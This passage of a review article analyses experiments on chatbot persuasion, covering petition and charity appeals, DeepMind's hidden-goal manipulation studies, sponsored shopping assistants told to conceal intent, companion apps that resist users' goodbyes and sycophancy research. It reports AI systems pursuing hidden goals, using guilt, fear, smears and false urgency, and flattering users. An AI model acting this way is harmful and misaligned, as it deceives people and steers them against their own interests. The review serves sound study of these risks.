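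Neither study included a group whose chatbot asked people to sign without first making a case. Some of the effect may therefore come from the request itself, or from the awkwardness of refusing after a long and friendly chat, rather than from the chatbot's arguments. Some people may also have signed because they thought the researchers wanted them to. People are less likely to do that when they have to give their name and email address than when they only give a rating, but it is still possible.

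### Eight ways to get a signature

In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot one of eight strategies, most drawn from earlier research on how to turn good intentions into action.

| Strategy | What the chatbot tried to do |
|---|---|
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid descriptions |
| Implementation intentions | Get the person to plan when, where and how they would act |
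| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to a stated intention, then to a pledge |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing |
| Information about the issue | Supply facts and evidence that the cause is important and urgent |
| Information about impact | Show how one person's action leads to measurable results |
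| Combined | Use any of the other seven, as the model saw fit |

All eight strategies increased signing. The combined strategy had the largest effect, at 23.7 percentage points, followed by implementation intentions (21.2) and commitment escalation (20.6). Information about the issue had the smallest, at 16.2, and the other four averaged about 19. These differences are larger than chance alone would normally produce (P = 0.002), although by a rough calculation chance accounts for about a third of the variation.

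The strategies differed far more in their effect on opinions. The gain in support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some strategies had no statistically significant effect. Information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, and it had worked best in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' 2025 experiments on political opinions.

The choice of strategy probably doesn't explain most of the rise in signing between the two studies. Both studies tested a prompt that used information about the issue, and its effect rose from about 12 points in the first to 16 in the second. Newer models or different petitions may account for much of the increase.

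*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) also suggests that the choice of technique matters little. In 1,017 conversations about donating to charity, the type of strategy barely predicted who gave. Donations were lower when persuaders tried to make people feel guilty, though they may have resorted to guilt when they were already failing.

### Do opinions and actions change together?

The first petition study combined five models with three kinds of persuasive conversation, making 15 conditions. For each condition, Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the average effects on support for the petition and on signing it. The correlation between these two effects was 0.05, and it was 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second study. A chatbot version's effect on opinions was therefore almost no help in predicting its effect on signing.

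Both correlations compare averages for groups, so they don't show that individuals who changed their minds were no more likely to sign. They are also very imprecise. The usual 95% interval for a correlation *r* across *n* conditions is

tanh(artanh(*r*) ± 1.96 ÷ √(*n* − 3))

where artanh puts the correlation on a scale on which its error is roughly normal, and tanh converts it back. For 15 conditions and a correlation of 0.05, the interval runs from −0.47 to 0.55. For eight conditions and a correlation of 0.18, it runs from −0.60 to 0.79. A true correlation of 0.5, which would make opinions a fairly useful guide to action, fits both results. With only eight conditions, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 before it counts as statistically significant.

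Noise in the averages makes a real link even harder to see. Each condition in the first study had only about 430 people, so chance could have moved its signing rate by almost five percentage points in either direction. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore correctly report no evidence of a correlation, but go too far in calling the two effects "uncorrelated". O'Keefe's much larger collection of studies is a good reason to expect some link.

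The comparison between prompts is stronger evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things, because it uses data from thousands of randomly assigned people rather than a handful of averages. In the first study, information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other prompts, but it raised signing slightly less (12 points, compared with 13). In the second study, it raised signing by 16 points, compared with 20 for the other strategies.

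How much people felt they had learned also correlated strongly with the effect on support but not with the effect on signing. Across the 15 conditions, the correlations were 0.87 (95% interval 0.65 to 0.96) for support and −0.15 (−0.61 to 0.39) for signing. The intervals don't overlap, even with so few conditions.

The most likely explanation is that the chatbot affected two groups of people differently. It changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, which political scientists call persuasion, and increased signing mainly among those who did, which they call mobilisation. Someone who opposes letting asylum seekers work may become much less opposed and still not sign a petition for it. More facts have little to teach people who have always favoured the policy, but they may never have got round to signing anything.

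This would explain why information about the issue did so well on one measure and so badly on the other, since facts are most useful to doubters, while plans and pledges suit people who already agree. The split comes from exploratory analyses, so it needs to be tested again. The researchers also checked whether supporters' ratings were already too high to rise, and concluded that this could not explain the pattern.

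This finding means that a chatbot may achieve a lot for a campaign without changing anyone's mind. In the earlier political experiments, people responded mainly to apparent evidence, which is reassuring, but the same may not hold for actions. Of the strategies that collected more signatures than facts did, several work through emotion or a wish to seem consistent.

### Raising money against professionals

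Caffier and colleagues tested AI fundraising with single written appeals. Participants read six short posts for cancer charities, three by GPT-4.5 and three by people, and could divide a $0.10 bonus among the charities and themselves. In the first experiment, where the human writers were students trained in behavioural science, each AI post received 14.2% of the bonus on average and each human post 12.7%. In the second, where the human writers were members of the public competing for a prize, the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%. Because the six posts competed for the same ten cents, the experiments are better evidence of which appeals attracted more money than of whether AI made people more generous overall.

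People also gave more to the posts they found more persuasive (correlations of 0.34 and 0.38). The petition results compared averages for whole conditions, so they don't contradict this. One of the three persuasiveness questions was whether the post made the reader want to donate, which is close to asking about donating itself.

AI had a much larger lead in conversation. In the last of their studies comparing AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues matched Claude Opus 4.6 against 18 professional fundraisers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a typed conversation of about ten minutes, each participant decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

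Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6p (95% interval 1.5p to 11.6p) and Claude increased it by 21.3p (16.6p to 26.0p). The difference between them was 14.7p (11.3p to 18.1p), or 14.7 percentage points of the bonus. More people donated after talking with Claude, and those who donated gave more. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is much less certain than the 14.7p difference because the estimate of the fundraisers' effect is imprecise.

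Claude was instructed to use information, which had been the weakest approach in the petition study, but here the information was concrete facts about what a donation to Save the Children achieves. A person who already thinks that children should not go hungry may still doubt that donating a pound will help, and these facts address that doubt. In Fishbein and Cappella's terms, they affect beliefs about what the action will lead to, while facts about the issue mostly explain why the cause deserves support.

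The two results are therefore compatible, but the charity study doesn't prove that facts about impact caused the effect, because Claude used only one strategy. Participants rated Claude above the fundraisers on all seven mechanisms the researchers asked about. The gap was largest for helping them plan how to act, which the prompt had not asked Claude to do. Participants may have rated Claude highly on every mechanism because it had convinced them.

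About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither Claude nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on this new donation, and Claude's lead was 1.4p, with an interval from −2.2p to 5.0p. The original lead had clearly not lasted at its full size, although a smaller one might have. Fading matters less for an action than for an opinion, because the charity keeps the first donation, and an organisation that has collected a signature also has an email address for its next request.

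### How much people gave up

Participants gave up little in taking any of these actions. Signing took a few moments, and the donations came out of small bonuses the researchers had just given them. The largest bonuses in the petition experiments were £2 and £4, and at those amounts the chatbot increased donations by £0.12 per person, or about 4% of the average bonus.

A trial in China tested a more expensive choice. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* covered 2,671 parents of girls aged 12 to 15, in places where families mostly pay for the vaccine themselves. After two weeks, 7.1% of the parents offered a chatbot had got their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of parents who received usual care. The trial had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect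 of extra attention to the subject. The parents also had more reason to act than someone asked by a stranger to support a cause, because they were deciding about their own child's health. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI's persuasiveness may be different for votes, large or regular donations, and other decisions with more at stake.

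## Experiments in which the chatbot manipulates or hides its goal

Most of the chatbots described so far relied on facts, or on claims that looked like facts, even when they did not disclose their purpose. In other experiments, researchers told chatbots to use manipulative tactics or gave them a goal that conflicted with the user's interests. The results give some idea of how much the tactics add to the effect of a hidden goal, and how often people notice either.

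### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the largest project of this kind, using the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro. Their nine experiments covered three tasks in each of three countries and had 10,101 participants (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India).

In the policy task, people considered a proposal such as replacing India's farm subsidies with a yearly cash payment. In the investment task, they divided an imaginary sum (1,000 dollars or pounds, or 100,000 rupees) between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health task, they compared two food supplements, one more effective but more likely to cause side effects.

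About a third of the participants had at least five exchanges with a chatbot that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked with a chatbot that had a hidden goal but was given no tactics and was told not to deceive people or make things up. The rest read static cards that favoured one side.

The researchers looked for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, blaming or smearing an out-group, making people doubt the sources around them, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. A second language model checked every chatbot reply in the policy task for these tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot had instructions to use them and in 8.8% when it did not. Appeals to fear, smears and appeals to guilt were the most common.

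The exact percentages are uncertain. The checking model was correct about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it agreed with human labellers only 57% of the time on difficult ones. Experts agreed poorly with both the model and those labellers, though slightly more with the model. The difference between the two chatbots is more reliable because the same model checked both.

The table gives the results as odds ratios relative to the cards, with 95% intervals in brackets. A belief counts as "strengthened" if someone who was neutral or already leaned towards the promoted side moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. The percentages for card readers come from the raw counts in the paper's appendix.

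| Task | Outcome | Card readers | Chatbot told to use tactics | Chatbot with only a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Strengthened belief | 47% | 1.46 (1.17 to 1.81) | 1.39 (1.12 to 1.73) |
| Policy | Flipped belief | 31% | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) | 1.83 (1.43 to 2.35) |
| Policy | Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 1.34 (1.13 to 1.58) | 1.25 (1.06 to 1.48) |
| Policy | Donated from bonus | 12% | 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58) | 1.25 (0.98 to 1.58) |
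| Investment | Strengthened belief | 17% | 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21) | 3.53 (2.71 to 4.61) |
| Investment | Flipped belief | 35% | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) | 3.05 (2.33 to 3.98) |
| Investment | Asked to see an adviser | 17% | 1.20 (0.96 to 1.49) | 1.16 (0.93 to 1.45) |
| Investment | Invested bonus | 52% | 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81) | 1.38 (1.16 to 1.63) |
| Health | Strengthened belief | 58% | 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) | 0.73 (0.58 to 0.93) |
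| Health | Flipped belief | 46% | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) | 0.79 (0.62 to 1.02) |
| Health | Asked to see an adviser | 20% | 1.07 (0.87 to 1.32) | 1.05 (0.85 to 1.29) |
| Health | Paid for a trial | 10% | 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) | 1.02 (0.77 to 1.36) |

The two chatbots differed significantly on only three of the 12 outcomes, which were strengthened beliefs about investments and both kinds of belief change about supplements. They did not differ significantly on any policy outcome, although the chatbot with orders used the tactics more than three times as often in policy conversations. This is the main evidence for measuring propensity separately from efficacy, because a developer who counted only tactics would have expected a much larger difference in outcomes.

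Even so, the chatbot with orders did as well as or slightly better than the other chatbot on all 12 outcomes. The same participants contributed to several outcomes, so these aren't 12 independent pieces of evidence, but they do suggest that the orders helped a little. The tactics may not be the reason, because the other chatbot was forbidden to deceive, which may have made it less effective.

In the policy conversations, people's beliefs changed less when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it used smears or tried to make them doubt their sources. Fear may be linked to less change because chatbots resort to it when the other person is already resisting, as with guilt in the charity conversations. No tactic was significantly linked to what people did afterwards.

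Participants' actions are also harder to interpret than their beliefs. In the policy task, they saw a petition that matched their final opinion, and the researchers counted signatures for the side the chatbot had promoted. A chatbot that changes minds will therefore collect more signatures even if it makes no one more willing to sign. In the investment task, people could stake a bonus on whatever strategy they had chosen, so investing it showed confidence in the strategy but not necessarily agreement with the chatbot. Asking to see a professional adviser is arguably sensible after getting financial tips from a chatbot.

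### Comparing tasks and countries

In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's public summary of the project, King (2026) wrote that the AI was least effective on health. The odds ratios support this, but they depend heavily on the cards. After talking with the chatbot instructed to manipulate, a larger share of eligible participants strengthened their belief in the health task (59%) than in the investment task (49%). The cards alone, though, had strengthened the beliefs of 58% of readers in the health task and 17% in the investment task, so the odds ratio was only 1.04 for health and 4.76 for investment.

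Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They had presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group and the investment cards as the views of financial analysts, and people may have found the reviews more convincing. The chatbot may also have been worse at discussing health. Participants rated it as more repetitive, less knowledgeable and less helpful in the health task than in the others, and the researchers suspect that its safety training made it stick closely to the information in its prompt. A group that saw no slanted material would have helped separate these explanations.

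Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The British and American groups differed from each other in 5 of 12. In the policy and health tasks, Indian participants were more willing to take the actions offered, although fewer strengthened their beliefs. The researchers conclude that results from one country may not apply in another.

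That advice is sensible, but these comparisons are weak evidence about chatbots. They combine everyone in a country, including people who only read cards, so they show that Indian participants responded differently to the tasks as a whole, but not whether the chatbot's advantage over the cards was larger or smaller in India. The policies and funds also differed between countries.

### Choices with a right answer

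The DeepMind experiments can't show whether a manipulative chatbot leads people to choose badly, because neither the safe fund nor the risky one was a bad choice. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave each decision one good option and three harmful ones.

The 233 participants, from Prolific and the Chinese platform WeChat, each made three imaginary decisions. Each decision had four options, three of them harmful. Some participants chose products, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine. The harmful options were a product that might not exist, one that cost more than the budget, and one with a subscription that would eventually exceed it. Others decided how to handle an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend, where the harmful options were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself. Participants rated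 the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again.

The assistant had three versions. The neutral one had instructions to act in the user's interest. The manipulative one had a scoring rule that gave it 100 points if the user came to favour a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. The third had the same rule plus a list of manipulation strategies from psychology. The table shows how often people's preferences changed.

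| Decision | Change in preference | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative, with listed strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | To a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchase | To the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problem | To a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problem | To the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8% for harmful changes in purchases, but the effect sizes in the results match 61.4% and 28.3%. The harmful changes include switches from one bad option to another, so the manipulative assistant talked fewer than 61.4% of people out of a good choice.

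The listed strategies made no clear difference, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to do harm. Their experiment supports this only weakly. It had about 39 people per assistant for each kind of decision, so it could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The manipulative assistant also had more than a hidden objective, since its prompt included instructions to work out the user's beliefs and emotions, and to consider the weaknesses that went with their personality, before choosing a strategy.

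DeepMind's chatbot with only a hidden goal is a cleaner test because its instructions forbade deception. On policy and investments, it did nearly as well as the version told to manipulate. Together, the two projects suggest that a capable model with a goal needs little instruction in how to manipulate people.

The effects in Sabour and colleagues' experiment look larger than most of DeepMind's, but the comparison groups probably explain much of this. Sabour and colleagues' neutral assistant actively helped people find the best option, so the gap between groups includes both its help and the manipulative assistant's harm. The gap between opposing chatbots in the election experiments also combines two effects. DeepMind's comparison groups saw slanted cards, which makes the gap smaller. The products in Sabour and colleagues' experiment were also imaginary and unbranded, so people had little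 to judge them by except the descriptions and the assistant's advice.

When Sabour and colleagues asked for general impressions of the assistant, most people voiced no suspicion. Among those who had discussed purchases, 13% of people with the manipulative version and 29% of people whose assistant had the listed strategies mentioned an ulterior motive. For emotional problems, the figures were 8% and 10%. Some people may have had doubts that they did not write down. Between 76% and 87% of people who used a manipulative assistant described it as helpful.

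One reason may be that the assistant was mostly pleasant. When it had the list, its most common strategy for emotional problems was to make the user feel good, which it did in 46% of replies, while it used guilt in only 5%.

### Shopping assistants with a hidden sponsor

Selling things is an obvious reason for companies to give an assistant a hidden goal. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue of Kindle titles. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so these were no worse than the others on average. A person who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

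When an ordinary search page listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chatbot showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. The share rose to 61.2% when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to take sponsored books. Almost all of the effect therefore came from what the chatbot wrote rather than where the books appeared. The researchers used five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found no significant differences between them.

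Only 22.3% of the people who used the persuasive chatbot said they had noticed any bias, but 80% of the books they named as promoted were sponsored. In another version, the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent. The share who noticed bias fell by about a third, to 14.6%. The share who chose a sponsored book fell to 40.7%, which halved the chatbot's effect from about 41 percentage points above chance to 21. At least with these models and prompts, a seller would have to give up a good deal of influence to lower the risk of being caught.

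Participants could keep their book or swap it for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created real interest in the books. But about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to the book they had just chosen, so many of them probably didn't care much which book they got and were easy to steer. Someone spending £500 of their own money on a washing machine might be harder to steer.

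In an earlier experiment, far more people noticed. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) asked 528 people in the UK to choose hypothetically between two Haruki Murakami novels after talking to an assistant built on GPT-4. The researchers had instructed the assistant to favour one of the novels subtly and without lying. One participant said they liked fantasy and crime. The assistant conceded that *Kafka on the Shore*, with its talking cats, was closer to fantasy, then praised the participant's openness to new genres and cited that openness as a reason to read *Norwegian Wood*.

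About 36% of people would have chosen differently if the chatbot had steered them in the opposite direction. As in the election experiments, this figure compares two chatbots steering in opposite directions, so each changed perhaps half that many choices. About 61% of participants noticed the steering, and 96% of those identified the right book.

The gap between 61% and 22% is probably due more to the set-up than to progress in AI. Werner and colleagues told participants that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. There were only two books, and the assistant mentioned the favoured one much more often. Participants could also earn £2 for recognising the steering. Shoppers who face a whole catalogue and get no warning have far fewer clues that they are being steered.

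Noticing the steering did not protect people much either. It still changed their choices, though perhaps by less. The researchers didn't ask about it until after people had chosen, so some may have noticed too late to choose differently. In the later experiment, most people still chose a sponsored book when the chatbot's page had clear "Sponsored" labels.

These results all come from single short conversations. Someone who used the same assistant for weeks, as in an eight-week field experiment on covert political persuasion, would have more chances to notice a pattern but would also receive far more of its messages.

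### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. Many earn money from advertising or subscriptions, so they benefit when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) looked at what happens when a user tries to leave.

The researchers sent 200 goodbyes to each of six apps. GPT-4o played the user, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells". After GPT-4o had chatted for four exchanges, the researchers sent a set phrase such as "It's time for me to head out." Two of the researchers classified the replies and judged 59% manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies, and including it lowers the average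 to 31%.

The most common tactic, in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics included claiming to be hurt, demanding an answer, and hinting that the user would miss something. In 13% of the manipulative replies, the chatbot wrote as if it were physically holding the user back.

This definition of manipulation is broad, since a friend might say "You're leaving already?" without any bad intent. The audit also can't show that the companies designed these replies. On some apps the researchers talked to popular characters, and users write the characters on Character.ai, so a clingy reply there may come from how a user wrote the character. Flourish gave no such replies, which shows that an app can work without them.

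De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics keep people talking by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. The companion answered with one of six scripted messages, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these messages and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

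| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" and a plea to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

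De Freitas and colleagues describe the increase as up to fourteenfold. That is roughly right for the number of messages, which was almost zero to begin with, but the largest increase in time was sixfold, or a little over 80 seconds.

Much of this extra engagement came from people trying to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. One person wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol", but many were polite, even when the chatbot had just refused to let them go.

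Hinting that the chatbot had one more thing to say worked differently. Everyone in that part of the sample who kept writing showed curiosity, usually by asking what it was. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. It made people more curious but did not make them expect to enjoy the conversation more.

The hint kept people longest and had no detectable effect on their intention to quit. Pleading kept them for less than half as long and put them off the app. When asked, people rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they apparently didn't blame the company for it. A firm that tested many replies and chose whichever held users longest might therefore arrive at this tactic without anyone intending to manipulate users.

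The experiment is less informative about people who say goodbye because they want to leave. The instructions told participants to say goodbye and wait for the reply. Participants had known the companion for at most 15 minutes. Guilt did not explain why anyone stayed, but it might matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

### False memories and bodily signals

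*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) reports that chatbots that interview witnesses can also affect what those witnesses believe about their own past. Psychologists have long known that a leading question can alter what a witness remembers, and a chatbot that asks follow-up questions has many opportunities to ask one. This influence is particularly hard to resist because people who doubt a claim about what they saw last week have mainly their own memory to check it against, whereas they could look up a claim about tax policy.

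Other researchers have given the chatbot information that the user never chose to share. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people debate GPT-4 Turbo while wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations, in which the chatbot argued against an opinion they held. In two of these, the chatbot received the measurements, either secretly or openly, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Participants learned about the measurements halfway through the session.

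Before participants knew about the measurements, they rated the chatbot with measurements 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale than the one without. Across the 93 conversations that researchers could analyse for changes of opinion, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of those with measurements and 26% of those without. After people learned about the measurements, the difference in ratings shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer statistically significant. The study found no clear sign that knowing weakened the effect on opinions, but it was too small to rule this out. Everyone also learned about the measurements at the same point, so tiredness or practice could also have affected the later conversations.

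The experiment doesn't show whether the chatbot read people's emotions correctly. It also doesn't show whether the measurements mattered, because the version without them also lacked the instruction to infer the person's state and adapt to it. The chatbot with both asked fewer questions and made more flat statements, which alone may have made it more persuasive. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in nearly all replies when the model had both the data and the instruction, in 15% with the instruction alone and in 3% with the data alone. Wei and colleagues could have isolated the effect of the measurements by giving some participants' chatbots the same instruction with another person's heartbeat.

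## Experiments with assistants that were not told to persuade

When researchers tell a chatbot to argue for a tax cut, they know which way a successful conversation will move people. An assistant without such instructions might pull everyone towards one view, make people surer of what they already thought, or bring people who disagree closer together, so researchers have to measure the direction of the change as well as its size. They may again compare the assistant with no chat or with a second model, but some use a balanced source instead, to judge whether most people would find the assistant's kind of influence acceptable.

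The average opinion can stay the same while people change a good deal. Take an invented choice between 0 and 100. Without a chatbot, people who were leaning high choose 70 on average, and people who were leaning low choose 30. With a chatbot, they choose 66 and 34. If the two camps are equally large, the overall average is 50 either way, but the gap between them has shrunk:

- without a chatbot: 70 − 30 = 40
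- with a chatbot: 66 − 34 = 32

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann call this gap polarisation and use it as their main measure.

In early work, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) tested a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side of an issue. People who received its suggestions were more likely to adopt that side's view, according to *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026). *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) cites later studies in which biased writing assistants changed people's attitudes without their noticing, and models with a partisan bias shifted opinions even though nobody had told them to persuade. More recent experiments also test models to which researchers have added no bias.

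### Persuasive techniques in everyday answers

*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) counted the persuasive techniques that five models use in simulated everyday conversations. The researchers turned 40 popular Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge into questions. A language model played the user in one of 15 styles, such as arguing or venting, and one of the five models replied. The replying model had minimal instructions in half of the 6,000 conversations and instructions to be as persuasive as possible in the other half.

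Another model then checked the replies for 40 techniques. When the models had minimal instructions, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one. The most common was logical appeal, in 68.9% of replies, followed by framing (presenting something in a particular light), in 34.3%. In conversations about mental health, the models used more emotional support, and 53.1% of replies contained encouragement.

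These figures sound alarming mainly because the definition is so broad. An assistant usually makes a logical appeal when it explains an answer, and it would be of little use if it never did. Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge that a reply can contain a technique without being persuasive. Because the users were simulated, they could not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed.

Among 372 popular Reddit comments on the same posts, 63.4% contained a persuasion technique and 22.6% a logical appeal. The human commenters appealed to negative emotions or cited personal experience more often than the models did. When the researchers told the models to persuade, framing became much more common, and the share of replies that encouraged the user to reflect fell from about 21% to 4%. Experiments with persuasive prompts may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary use, because these prompts make models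 less likely to help people think for themselves.

### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

*DeliberationBench* measures the effect of chatbots on real people and compares it with that of a deliberative poll. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens answers questions about policy, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers again. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Of these, 34 concerned how chatbots should behave, and the rest covered topics such as taxes, voting and energy.

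The experiment had 4,088 American participants. Three-quarters of them discussed one topic for about ten minutes with one of six models instructed to act as a discussion partner, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The rest chatted about travel. On a scale from 0 to 10, answers in the discussion group changed by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on those about chatbots, counting changes in either direction. Some of this change is noise, since people rarely give exactly the same answer twice.

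Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support in the chats. This relationship was statistically significant for the political proposals and for those about chatbots, but it did not appear among people who had chatted about travel. The six models had much the same influence, although participants liked some of them more than others.

Using deliberative polls as the standard assumes that a fair process makes the resulting change of opinion acceptable, whatever its direction. People on opposite sides of an issue could accept that assumption. But somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefings, and public debate may have changed since the poll. A model with better information might also be right to move people the other way. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge these problems and do not recommend training models to match the polls. They also point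 out that chats and polls could move opinions in the same direction by different means, so someone who simply believed GPT-5 would count the same as someone who had weighed the arguments.

The polls brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, but the chats did not. Opinions became slightly more spread out after the chats, though not significantly more so than in the travel group. The researchers suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, but they did not test this.

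### Holding a position or following the user

Frantzi and colleagues studied both kinds of influence in spoken conversations. They asked 616 people in the UK to place their view of feminism on a scale from "not gone far enough" (0) to "gone too far" (10). Some then talked for about ten minutes with GPT-4o, which either was told to defend one of these positions or was not assigned one. Even the versions with a position were not told to persuade. A control group instead recorded a short statement of their own views. The table shows the effects relative to the control group and the share of conversations in which the model showed each behavior.

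| Model's assigned position | Effect on opinion, in points | Gave evidence | Addressed the user's reasons | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 towards "not far enough" | 73% | 74% | 98% |
| Not gone far enough | 0.96 towards "not far enough" | 98% | 85% | 87% |
| Gone too far | 0.38 towards "too far" | 88% | 52% | 87% |

With no assigned position, GPT-4o moved opinion about as far as it did when told to argue that feminism had gone too far. It moved people towards one side, and its effect was larger among those who had started out disagreeing with that side. A model that only followed its users would have pushed them in opposite directions. GPT-4o apparently leaned towards that side, and it argued better when its assigned position matched that leaning. When it had to argue the other way, it addressed the reasons of only about a quarter of the people who disagreed with it.

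The model was nevertheless sycophantic in nearly all conversations. Frantzi and colleagues counted a conversation as sycophantic if the model reinforced the user's opinion and avoided seriously challenging it, even if it raised weak objections. People in these conversations felt better and thought the model agreed with them more, but their opinions did not change more. The researchers conclude that a model can sound agreeable while arguing against the user's opinion.

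The evidence that sycophancy had no effect on opinion is weak. The researchers did not vary sycophancy at random, and they had few conversations without it for comparison. Their estimate is −0.05 points with a standard error of 0.25, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.54 to 0.44. That interval includes an effect as large as that of the model with no assigned position. The study also covered only one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired.

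Sycophancy can affect the content of a conversation as well as its tone. A sycophantic model can select facts that support a person's view and leave out the rest, which gives the person new reasons for their view and could strengthen it. Praise may make the conversation pleasant without adding any new reasons.

### Effects of sycophancy on certainty

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 Americans. Participants discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or healthcare with a chatbot told either to affirm or to challenge their views (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). A control group chatted about cats and dogs.

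The sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeable ones did the opposite. The third experiment separated the effect of facts from that of validation by testing chatbots that agreed or disagreed, either with or without giving facts. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. People also considered the disagreeable chatbots highly biased but the sycophantic ones unbiased, even though the sycophantic ones gave them only one side.

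These chatbots had instructions to be sycophantic. The first two experiments also included chatbots without such instructions, and Conlon and Schwardmann report that those chatbots had no effect on political attitudes.

In a much smaller experiment by Song and colleagues, 83 people used a chatbot to prepare for an online discussion with another person. The chatbot opposed their views, supported them or stayed balanced. People whose chatbot had opposed them changed their opinions more during the discussion, but they trusted the chatbot less. Those whose chatbot had supported them used more agreeable language with the other person.

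### Effects of sycophancy on judgement

People may especially welcome support after a quarrel. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

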